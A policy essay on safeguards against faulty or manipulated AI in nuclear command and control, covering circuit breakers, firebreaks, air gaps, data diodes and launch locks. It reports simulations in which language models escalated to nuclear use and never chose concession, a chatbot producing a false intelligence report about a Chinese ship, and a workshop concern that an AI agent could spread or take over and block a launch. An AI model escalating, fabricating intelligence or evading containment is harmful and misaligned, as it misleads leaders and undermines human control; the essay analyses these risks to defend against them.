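# Circuit Breakers for Nuclear Command and Control Systems That Use AI

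## Nuclear command and control and the idea of a circuit breaker

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of sensors, people, procedures and communication links through which a nuclear-armed state detects an attack, decides how to respond and directs its weapons. Many of these networks now use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly in supporting roles as far as outsiders can tell. A circuit breaker for NC3 is a proposed safeguard that would detect faulty or manipulated AI output, interrupt its path towards a launch decision and return control to people. No state has publicly described fielding a complete one. The idea came from electrical engineering by way of the stock market, and some older nuclear safeguards already do parts of the same job.

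### From sensor to launch crew

American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2) from nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). NC2 is the President's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. NC3 covers the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and personnel that put the President's direction into effect (Cortino and Murphy, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, 2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, the general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means. The distinction matters because AI can shape the information a President acts on without changing who holds the authority to act. Even a President who alone can order a launch relies on satellites, radars, software and officers for a picture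 of the attack.

The American system is the best documented, and it grew piece by piece over seventy years. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it contains 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, and Shanahan puts the Air Force's share at more than 100. The Pentagon gives it five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces (which includes stopping an operation or disabling weapons) and managing forces through training, deployment and maintenance.

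In an attack, infrared satellites would detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars at sites from California to Greenland would then track the missile in mid-flight. The two kinds of sensor work on different physical principles, so a fault in one should not show up in the other. Requiring both is known as dual phenomenology. In *On the Precipice* (2026), Peter Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, describes the later steps in an imagined Russian first strike. Military commanders and the President's advisers join a series of secure conferences, first to assess the warning data, then to confirm the launch and coordinate a response, and finally to oversee the sending of orders. A president who decides to strike chooses from prepared options, which a military aide carries in a briefcase, and proves his identity with codes on a card. The Pentagon's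 command centre turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and sends it over several routes at once. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together. Most American weapons also have a permissive action link, a coded lock that must open before the weapon will arm.

In an attack by intercontinental missiles, all of this has to happen within 15 to 30 minutes. Missiles launched from submarines may leave only a few minutes.

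A circuit breaker for AI belongs near the beginning of the sequence because the safeguards at the end don't test whether the attack is real. The codes, locks and two-person rules establish only that the launch order is genuine. If a false warning persuades the President to give that order, the missiles will still launch even if every later safeguard works perfectly.

### Always and never

NC3 has to meet two competing requirements. The weapons must always work when the President orders their use, however badly the network is damaged, and they must never work by accident or without that order. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma. Hays uses the technical terms "positive control" for the first requirement and "negative control" for the second.

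A circuit breaker sits on the line between them. Each time it trips, or interrupts the line, it serves "never" but somewhat weakens "always". A false trip interrupts sound information and might leave a country unable to answer a real attack in time, while a missed trip lets bad information through. With a given detector, engineers usually can't make one error rarer without making the other more common.

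How harmful a false trip would be depends on a country's plans for retaliation. Launch under attack means firing after sensors report incoming missiles and before they land. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to target, so a government may want to launch them before they are destroyed. Under such a plan, a ten-minute pause could use up half or all of the available time. A second-strike force, meaning the weapons that would survive a nuclear attack and could still retaliate, removes much of the pressure to launch quickly. Submarines at sea are the main example. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can let a breaker trip, re-examine the evidence and respond later.

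The terminology is not settled. Hays uses "launch on tactical warning" for firing on a confirmed warning and "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also separates launch on warning from launch under attack in its list of abbreviations. The American plans are deliberately ambiguous. According to Hays, they contain elements of firing on warning, firing after the first detonations and riding out the whole attack, and Washington does not disclose which it would favour. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how long a delay the American system could tolerate, which is the number a circuit breaker's designers would most need.

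### Where AI is in use

Nuclear warning systems have used automation from the start. In the 1950s the SAGE air defence network used some of the first large computers to process radar data, and the early missile-warning radars relied on automatic signal processing to filter out clutter. By the 1970s American satellites used automated recognition of infrared signatures to tell missile plumes from their background. Machine learning is a newer addition, in which software derives its rules from data and its makers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer.

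The public evidence for AI use in nuclear command and control is strongest in early warning. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. Hays describes continuing work on data fusion, which combines readings from many sensors into one picture, to help operators distinguish missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight. The Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Better discrimination would mean fewer false alarms and more time to deliberate, so a safeguard that discouraged these uses altogether could leave the system worse off.

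AI could also support planning and advice to leaders. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which directs the country's nuclear forces, discussed this use in his October 2024 *Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*. He said the command was developing decision-support tools that would use AI, under human leadership, to help leaders respond to complex situations with little time. While the tools were being developed, he also called for research into some of their main risks, including the cascading effects of AI models, unexpected behaviour, and the indirect entry of AI into nuclear decision-making.

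In March 2026 Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, used firmer language, telling a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" in analysing vast streams of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, quotes this testimony. But three months after the testimony, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) described nuclear AI as "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The one nuclear use it singles out as still moving ahead is cyber defence of NC3.

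The two accounts are compatible because Strategic Command's mission is wider than NC3, and a headquarters can analyse data with AI every day without using it where officers judge a warning or present options to the President. Hays reports that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to use AI at those points. Correll's testimony is therefore good evidence that AI is used close to the nuclear mission, but weak evidence that it is used in the steps from warning to launch.

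AI may cause trouble even if it is only in systems close to NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its NC3, but Correll's testimony has since made that harder to say with confidence. Shanahan also judged that indirect integration through neighbouring systems is "all but certain", which remains more credible. Intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and information networks all feed the nuclear picture, and leaders may not know that AI helped produce what they are reading. A circuit breaker inside NC3 could inspect the output of the AI that NC3 contains, but it could do little about an intelligence summary that arrived from elsewhere with no label to show that a language model had drafted it.

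There is much less evidence about Russia and China. *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* includes an account of a missile detection in which equipment registered the launch, but personnel analysed the missile's flight and made the final judgement on whether it was valid. This puts a human check in the right place, but a single account cannot establish how the whole system runs. Some of what is known about the hardware is also inferred. *Early warning*, an independent reference page on Russia's forces, lists six launches of new warning satellites and says that four of the satellites may have been operational in January 2026. Observers who are unsure which satellites work cannot say what software handles the satellites' data.

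China's military journals discuss AI openly, but in general terms. Yuan (2026) cites articles on how military AI changes the balance of offence and defence and how generative AI might strengthen forces in future wars. Such articles show professional interest but do not describe what China has installed. Both governments have affirmed human control over nuclear use in broad terms, which leaves open what the software supporting that decision may do. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to integrate AI into nuclear command and control, but names no particular system.

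SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* probably describes AI's role in NC3 about as well as public sources allow. Every nuclear-armed state keeps details of its NC3 secret, but AI is clearly used in developing and operating many of the systems. SIPRI reports a working assumption that AI is used mainly for support functions such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. The designer of a circuit breaker would want an inventory of where AI is used instead of an assumption, but only the governments concerned could currently compile one.

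### From electrical panels to battlefields

An electrical circuit breaker is a switch that opens automatically when too much current flows through it. A sustained overload heats a metal strip until it bends, while the surge from a short circuit triggers an electromagnet. Either one releases a spring that separates the contacts and stops the current. Nobody has to diagnose the fault first, because the breaker responds only to the current, and engineers set the limit in advance. An ordinary household breaker then stays open until somebody closes it by hand, which gives them a chance to find out what went wrong before restoring the current.

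Stock exchanges adopted the name "circuit breaker" and part of the logic behind it. After the Black Monday crash of October 1987, the New York Stock Exchange introduced halts that stop all trading when a major index moves too far too fast. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by more than 9 per cent, most of it within minutes, as trading algorithms reacted to one another. Market-wide halts had proved too coarse, so exchanges added breakers for individual stocks. Economists still disagree about how well such halts calm a market.

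The military version of this idea comes from Kyle Brown, an infantry battalion commander, Julian Gould, a mathematician, and Jesse Hamilton, a lecturer in military ethics who once traded bonds. In *Preventing a flash war*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, they argue that AI systems on opposing sides could escalate a conflict much as trading algorithms drove down prices in 2010, through responses that are each sensible in isolation but disastrous together. They doubt that human oversight alone would stop the escalation. Commanders with minutes to act may defer to the machine, and human investors made the 2010 crash worse by selling as prices fell.

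The proposed circuit breaker would rely on an "escalation metric" that combines quantities such as the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. International treaties would require every military AI system to contain a breaker tied to this metric. If the fighting escalated too quickly, the breaker would temporarily pause or scale back offensive operations across all autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening during the pause.

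Brown, Gould and Hamilton raise two difficulties themselves. The first is that a stock exchange can halt trading without traders' consent because it runs the market, but no central authority runs a war. They address this with the treaty requirement, and cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent for international enforcement. However, that body deals with chemicals and facilities that inspectors can visit, while the proposed breaker would be code inside weapons that every army keeps secret. The second difficulty is that an aggressor could take what it wants while staying below the threshold, then benefit when the defender's response trips the breaker. They suggest more sensitive metrics and an allowance for proportionate defence. They acknowledge that defenders might suffer short-term tactical defeats, but consider this acceptable to keep a skirmish from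 becoming a broader war.

A general defending a border might accept that trade-off, but a government that believes nuclear missiles are on their way would find that much harder. The proposal needs considerable changes before it fits NC3, starting with its metric. The metric counts combatants, fronts and weapon types, which describe a war already under way, but a false missile warning can appear in peacetime, when all three are zero. An NC3 breaker would instead have to measure the quality of information, by checking whether independent sensors agree, whether the data show signs of tampering, and whether the AI is working under conditions its makers tested.

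The lack of a central authority, on the other hand, matters less. Each country's NC3 has a chain of command with someone at the top, so a government could install a breaker on its own system without anyone's permission. But unlike a trading halt, which stops everyone on the exchange, the breaker would pause only one side, and any missiles the other side had really launched would keep coming.

Here, the counterpart of the aggressor who stays below the threshold is an attacker who supplies false data just plausible enough to pass. An enemy might also trip the breaker deliberately, to blind a country's warning staff shortly before a real attack. Continued surveillance is the feature that carries over best. If a breaker cuts off the AI's interpretation but leaves the underlying sensor readings in front of the officers, an attacker gains much less by tripping it.

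### Firebreaks

Arms control specialists have developed a similar idea, which they call firebreaks. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. It argues that keeping a "human in the loop" is necessary but cannot prevent every kind of accident that AI might cause, and that specific recommendations have so far been "tentative and scattershot". The partners intend to draw up a menu of concrete policies, use tabletop exercises and other feedback to judge whether they suit the United States, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether they would work there. The last step matters because a safeguard that fits a country with many submarines at sea may not fit one without them.

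Kimball gave the idea its most explicit wording in a July 2026 speech. Kimball said nuclear-armed states should build automated, fail-safe "tripwires" or "firebreaks" into advanced command-and-control systems to block any action leading to nuclear use or escalation without human approval. For example, algorithms that assist early warning should stay physically disconnected from launch authority, and AI-assisted software should not select nuclear targets, either in war plans or during a war. By September, Kimball was proposing technical talks on automated firebreaks among the major nuclear-armed states.

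A firebreak in a forest is a strip of ground cleared before any fire starts. Both of Kimball's examples, a missing connection and a ban, are firebreaks in this sense. They have no sensor or threshold, so they cannot fail to trip. A circuit breaker lets AI output through in ordinary conditions and acts only when something looks wrong. A permanent barrier is simpler and easier to trust, but it does not stop an AI system with no connection to the launch controls from misleading the people who have access to them. A circuit breaker is meant to address that risk.

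### The parts of a breaker

Any circuit breaker needs something to measure, a condition that triggers it, a path to interrupt and a way to restore normal operation. The table compares the NC3 version with its predecessors.

| | Household breaker | Stock-market halt | Battlefield breaker (Brown, Gould and Hamilton) | NC3 breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it monitors | Electric current | Speed and size of price moves | Escalation metric | Reliability of AI output and of the data behind it |
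| When it trips | Current exceeds a fixed limit | Prices cross a preset limit | Fighting escalates too quickly | Evidence of error or tampering reaches a threshold |
| What it interrupts | The circuit | Trading | Offensive action by AI-enabled forces | The path from AI output to a launch decision |
| Who resets it | A person, by hand | The exchange, under its rules | Not specified; the pause is temporary | Authorised people, after a check |

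The last column is a design proposal. No government has published a specification for such a device, and each entry leaves open choices that nobody has made in public. A breaker could monitor the sensor data going into an AI system, the assessment coming out, or whether that assessment agrees with a second source. It could interrupt a single recommendation on one officer's screen or take an entire data-fusion system out of service. Interrupting one recommendation may leave other routes open for the same error, but shutting down the whole system may remove a tool that the staff no longer know how to work without.

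The hardest question of authority is who may reset the breaker. On power lines, some breakers close again automatically because many faults are brief, as when a branch touches the wire and falls away. An automatic reset in NC3 would restore the suspect information before anyone had examined it, so a person has to do it, within minutes and possibly under attack. That person would then control part of what the President sees while the President decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Even if the breaker itself is NC3 equipment, who may open and close it is a question of command, which a government would have to settle before its engineers could build the breaker.

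## How AI could push a crisis towards nuclear use

A circuit breaker responds only to the faults its designers had in mind. For AI in and around NC3, five faults matter most: a false or invented warning, false data from an enemy, a list of options that omits restraint, a conventional strike that hits something nuclear, and rival systems that react to each other faster than people can follow. In all five, a leader rather than a machine decides whether to use nuclear weapons, but does so with a wrong picture of events, too few options or too little time.

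### False warnings and planted ones

A harmless event can trigger a false warning, as in 1983, when Soviet satellites registered sunlight on high clouds as American missiles. Machine-learning software that classifies such signals is trained on test flights, space launches and simulations, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack. It may label an unfamiliar pattern a missile with a high confidence score. Data-fusion software then combines that score with other readings, and the officers who call the warning conference see the combined result rather than the original signal. Radar should contradict the satellites a few minutes later, but if the same software interprets both kinds of sensor, one flaw can corrupt both readings. They then no longer provide the independent confirmation that dual phenomenology requires.

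Language models can create false warnings without any sensor data, because they sometimes produce statements that are not in their source material. A model summarising intelligence traffic could add a missile unit's movement that nobody observed. If a second model draws on that summary and an analyst cites both, the invented movement appears to have two sources. Shanahan describes the general problem as cascading effects, in which a minor error spreads between connected systems and does disproportionate damage when the network contains several AI models.

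An enemy could start the same chain on purpose. Shanahan's examples include faked audio or video of a leader speaking in a crisis, and tailored disinformation that distorts strategic warning indicators or a military's internal messages. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them. It also describes recent Chinese wargames on how to "break intelligence" by distorting what an opponent's AI perceives.

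The deception could also come from a third party outside the crisis. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) defines catalytic nuclear war as a war or escalating crisis between two nuclear-armed states that a third party deliberately brings about. Strategists have long worried about this. In the older literature, the third party was a smaller nuclear state, an ally hoping to draw in its patron, or a terrorist group. Panda's title adds "self-sovereign" AI. A planted false signal is harder for a breaker to catch than a sensor fault, because whoever planted it will have tried to make it look reliable.

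### A menu without restraint

Software could help prepare the options from which an American president chooses. Suppose planners ask a decision-support tool to rank responses to a reported attack by how much damage each would prevent and how quickly forces could carry it out. Waiting ten minutes for better radar data and telephoning the other side's leader both score badly on these criteria, and the tool ranks three strikes highest. The staff, short of time, brief the President on only those three, and the President picks the smallest, believing it is the cautious choice.

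Every figure in that briefing may be correct, in which case a circuit breaker that checks only the quality of information would not trip. This fault needs a different kind of rule, written long before the crisis, perhaps one that blocks any AI-assisted menu of options unless it includes waiting and talking.

The omission is more dangerous when leaders must decide quickly. AI Frontiers notes that leaders tend to "lock in" on the first ideas raised, and that in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 many of the most dangerous options came up in the early days, before further discussion eliminated them. Kennedy's advisers had almost two weeks to notice what was missing from the first list, while a president's advisers today might have 15 minutes under a plan to launch on warning.

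### Strikes on nuclear targets, and speed

A conventional war can reach nuclear forces by mistake because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment or use similar equipment, which specialists call entanglement. One radar may serve both air defence and missile warning, and similar trucks may carry conventional and nuclear missiles. An AI system could pick out a launcher or command post among thousands of candidate targets, a commander could approve the list in bulk, and the strike could destroy part of the rival's nuclear force. The rival could not tell whether this was an error or the start of an attack meant to disarm it, so it would have a reason to use its remaining nuclear weapons while it still could.

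Some of these steps have already happened, though separately. Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024 and nuclear-capable bombers on their airfields in June 2025. Those attacks were deliberate, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so striking such targets does not automatically lead to nuclear use. Large-scale targeting has also produced errors. In February 2026 an American missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that its systems did not exchange data, according to *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (The Decoder, 2026). Neither failure requires AI, but the pace of that day's attacks left little time to find an old note. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that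 American forces hit 1,000 targets that day, the first of the war, and relied on the AI-enabled Maven system to coordinate the attacks.

AI could alarm a rival state even without being used in an attack. Shanahan argues that a system able to reliably locate mobile launchers and submerged submarines would weaken a state's confidence in its second-strike force and add to the incentive to attack first. A circuit breaker in the threatened state's NC3 would not help, because the alarming information would be true. The safeguard would have to be in the attacker's targeting software, for example as a list of objects that no AI-generated strike plan may include.

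Brown, Gould and Hamilton designed their battlefield breaker for mutual reaction, in which each side's software responds to the other side's moves. Suppose that one side's software detects jamming and recommends a higher state of alert for air defences. The other side's software treats the alert as a sign of attack and recommends dispersing missile launchers, which the first side's software then interprets as preparation to fire. Each recommendation is defensible, and officers approve each one within seconds. Militaries can hardly rehearse for this because, as AI Frontiers points out, no state will reveal its real AI capabilities. Two opposing systems will therefore probably interact for the first time in a live confrontation.

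AI Frontiers also argues that AI-enabled hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes, but submarine-launched missiles can already leave as little time. The newer difficulty is that the two sides' systems can provoke each other before anyone fires. A circuit breaker would have to measure how fast this is happening, even though one of the systems runs on the other side's equipment.

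### What commanders believe

Most of these chains depend on what someone believes, and Shanahan makes the fullest argument about this. In 2025 he wrote that the gravest risks, such as automating launch authority, are well understood and relatively easy to prohibit. He worried more that AI spread across the nuclear enterprise and the systems around it might give leaders false confidence in what they know. He thought officials should, at a minimum, have to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He was also wary of AI agents, which act across networks with little supervision, because he expected enforcing limits on an agent to be much harder than directing it towards a task.

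Shanahan (2026) put the argument more sharply a year later, on 11 September 2026, in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*. He said the most consequential risks may come from AI that alters the information environment, speeds up decisions, acts on people's behalf and ends up "shaping what commanders believe to be true", rather than from AI with direct authority over the weapons.

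The speech distinguishes automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, from "epistemic capture", which it describes as more insidious. The second term suggests a deeper dependence. An officer with automation bias accepts a wrong answer despite having better evidence at hand, but one whose AI has also chosen the sources, summarised the history and framed the question may have no independent evidence to check the answer against. If that is the right reading, human review of the output would do little good unless the reviewer had a separate way to check the facts.

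Slovic, a psychologist of risk, and Lin, a scholar of security technology, argue that present AI could help to start a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information (*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, 2026).

Outsiders can't easily test such claims, because influence on what people believe leaves few traces and nuclear headquarters don't publish their mistakes. But one week after Shanahan's speech, CNN reported a case that closely fits his argument.

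### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. This account comes from CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst at a special operations command had queried an AI chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN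 Reports*).

According to the CNN passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials discovered the mistake just before the military was due to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the underlying intelligence and found that the analyst had used AI. CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying.

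People stopped the operation by going back to the evidence behind the report. Keating notes that CNN's story does not explain exactly how the error came to light, so what prompted them to check is unknown. If a routine review caught the error, the military had a working safeguard, although a late one, but if one officer happened to have doubts, the military was lucky. CNN also found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI-generated information, which makes luck somewhat more plausible.

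The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's judgement. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a story by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, says that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond either. Boarding a Chinese ship would have caused a serious confrontation, but many steps lie between that and nuclear use. Human analysts also make such mistakes without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the data's source.

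A breaker could not have inspected the error because it came from an analyst's desk, outside NC3. The raw intelligence was still available, and the officials had time to read it while the boarding party prepared. Officers assessing a missile warning might also have the raw data, but they would have only minutes to reach a judgement.

### Language models in the leader's chair

Researchers have also tested how language models act when put in charge of imaginary countries in a crisis. An early and much-cited experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024). In each run, a single model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in three scenarios: a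 calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five showed some escalation, often in sudden and unpredictable jumps, and the nations tended to fall into arms races. Nuclear use was rare, and most common with a base version of GPT-4, whose explanation for one strike included the words "We have it! Let's use it." This version lacked the usual safety training.

Those models are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate test in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders of nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed its opponent, sent a public signal and then chose an action on a scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match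 the signal.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons meant for use against military forces. This is the 95 per cent rate of nuclear use that made headlines. AI Frontiers describes it as models reaching for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time, but it is a share of games, not decisions. Full strategic attacks were rare. The models never chose an option to concede or surrender, even when they were losing. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

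GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. In open-ended games it was restrained and lost every time. When it knew that the game would end on a fixed turn, it escalated steeply as the end approached and won three-quarters of its games. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it seem cautious. Missile warnings normally involve time pressure, so this is probably the study's most useful finding for NC3, although it comes from a handful of games with one model.

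Having a model play a leader in a simulated crisis can reveal how it ranks options under given instructions. This helps planners judge whether the model might leave out restraint when it drafts options for a real leader. If it never chooses concession in the simulation, planners should check whether it also omits concession from the options it drafts. The games also show that a model's answers can change with a detail such as a time limit, which a staff officer might include in a request without considering its effect.

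Payne's results cannot show how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons. The models had sole authority, with no advisers or generals to object, and no real cities were at risk. The rules rewarded winning, and a model may treat an obviously artificial crisis as a game. The tournament also had no human players, so it does not support the *New York Post* headline, which AI Frontiers calls accurate, that the models were more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared the two more directly by giving 214 national security experts and teams simulated by models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. People and models broadly agreed but differed markedly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models' choices also depended on which model the researchers used and whether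 it first simulated a discussion among the players.

### The case that the danger is overstated

AI Frontiers disputes the premise of such games, that a leader would hand the decision to a machine or follow its advice. A suitable model would have to withstand an enemy's manipulation of its input data, which has proved very hard to achieve. American law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have authority to launch. A deeper, political objection is that people who rise to lead nuclear-armed states are confident in their own judgement, and authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share such a decision. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to make it.

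Militaries also have less use for AI in nuclear war than in conventional war, where they need help finding and tracking moving targets, according to the article. Most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

This argument is persuasive on launch authority, though the procurement count adds little because a secret nuclear project is unlikely to appear in a published request. The argument does not address Shanahan's concern, however. AI Frontiers argues that leaders are unlikely to blindly follow an AI against their own judgement, but nobody in the ship case knowingly did that. The commanders appear to have trusted what looked like an ordinary intelligence report. AI Frontiers agrees with much of the wider concern, and argues that AI is making humans more likely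 to start a nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed.

A more serious objection to a breaker that trips too readily is that it could deprive leaders of the extra time that AI-assisted early warning could give them. The Federation of American Scientists expects early warning to provide this benefit. Shanahan also counts better early warning among AI's potentially stabilising effects, but he expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in them.

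How much AI would help depends on where the extra time comes from. Once a missile is in flight, faster processing can save a few minutes at most. Recognising an enemy's preparations could add hours or days, but trucks leaving a garrison are much more ambiguous than a rocket plume, and a fabricated report about them would be harder to disprove. No government has published error rates for its warning system with and without AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether a breaker that disconnected the AI would improve or worsen officers' judgement.

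## Keeping AI separate from the authority to launch

A government can keep AI separate from the launch controls without knowing how often the AI is wrong. A permanent barrier works equally well against a software bug, a signal planted by an enemy and an unforeseen fault, but it protects only against launches that no person ordered.

### Disconnecting warning from launch

Kimball wants the AI that assists early warning to stay physically disconnected from launch authority, not just separated from it by software. Access rules can keep two programs apart on the same network, but a bug, a stolen password or a careless administrator can defeat the rules. None of those failures opens a path between two machines that share no cable or radio link, a separation security engineers call an air gap.

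AI agents have added a reason for air gaps. Participants in a February 2025 workshop suggested using air gaps to stop agents from spreading into other systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). The possibility that an agent might take over and prevent a launch also came up at the workshop. A government that relies on deterrence would count that as a failure of "always", and an air gap would guard against it too.

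Air gaps can fail, because people still have to bring in software updates and new data. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, is thought to have spread by USB drive to computers with no internet connection. A complete gap would also make warning software useless, since officers need to see what it has found.

A one-way data link, or data diode, is a compromise between no connection and a two-way one. It is usually an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The receiving machine has no light source, so it cannot send anything back, whatever its software does. One drawback is that it cannot request lost data, so the sender has to repeat the data or add extra bits from which the receiver can reconstruct what is missing.

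A designer could use such links at several points in NC3. One between the sensors and the AI would let the software read radar data but never alter the radar's records. Another could carry maintenance readings out of a missile silo to software that predicts breakdowns, without giving that software a route into the silo. The launch network would have no incoming link from any AI system. Governments do not publish where they have installed such links, so outsiders cannot tell how many already exist.

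A data diode restricts data to one direction but does not check whether they are true, so a false missile track passes through as easily as a real one. An officer then reads the track on a screen and describes it over a secure telephone to a commander, who briefs the President. People whose job is to pass on such information have then carried a false report across every gap in the network.

Engineers may also struggle to decide where the gap should go, because AI works across nuclear systems rather than as a single piece of hardware, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026).

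### Keeping AI out of target selection

Kimball's other proposal would bar AI-assisted software from choosing nuclear targets. The ban would cover war plans written in peacetime and "adaptive" targeting, in which algorithms would devise new strikes after an attack. Target lists need their own protection because an error in one can go straight into an order. A president who picks a prepared option approves every target in it and has no time to examine each one. The crew who receive the order check that it is authentic, but this cannot reveal a badly chosen target.

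The Federation of American Scientists' workshop also placed planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses. Its participants thought AI could improve planning only if it had a great deal of data about both sides' forces that reflected facts on the ground rather than theory. Planners have no such data on nuclear war, so they could not check the software's choices against real results.

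This ban would be harder to enforce than an air gap. An inspector can look for a cable, but would struggle to trace the influence of software that sorted satellite photographs two years before a planner used them. If that software wrongly labelled a warehouse as a command post, a planner might select it as a target because of the AI's mistake. A workable rule might let AI describe objects but require planners to choose targets themselves and record the evidence for each, so that they at least know which descriptions to check.

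### Locks, pairs of people and strong links

Long before AI, nuclear engineers worked on the related problem of making a weapon respond only to a deliberate, authorised order. Permissive action links were one answer. The earliest, from the 1960s, were mechanical combination locks. Later versions accept codes of six or 12 digits, and too many wrong entries disable the weapon. Designers also placed the locks deep inside the warhead, so that an attempt to bypass one would leave the weapon unusable.

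The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) describes coded locks as a way to delay a deliberate unauthorised act while making authorised use easy. It also describes coded controls outside the warhead. One such control must receive a code before the bombs or cruise missiles aboard a bomber can begin to arm, and another must receive a code before an intercontinental missile can launch. None of these locks can stop a missile already in flight.

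If faulty software sent a launch command without the code, the weapon would not respond. This protection works only as long as the software cannot access the codes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had for years set the code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused permissive action links with a different set of controls. The correction matters to the history of the locks, but a lock protects very little if everybody knows its code.

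Codes also protect less as a war goes on. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American safeguards focus on preventing unauthorised use before the President has authorised any strike, and the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike, when commanders need more flexibility. An AI system that could not obtain a code in peacetime might, during a war, be working beside people who have one.

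The two-person rule addresses the risk from a single insider. According to the Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)*, the rule is meant to ensure that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers compare the code in an order with one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is kept in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. They must then turn separate keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both.

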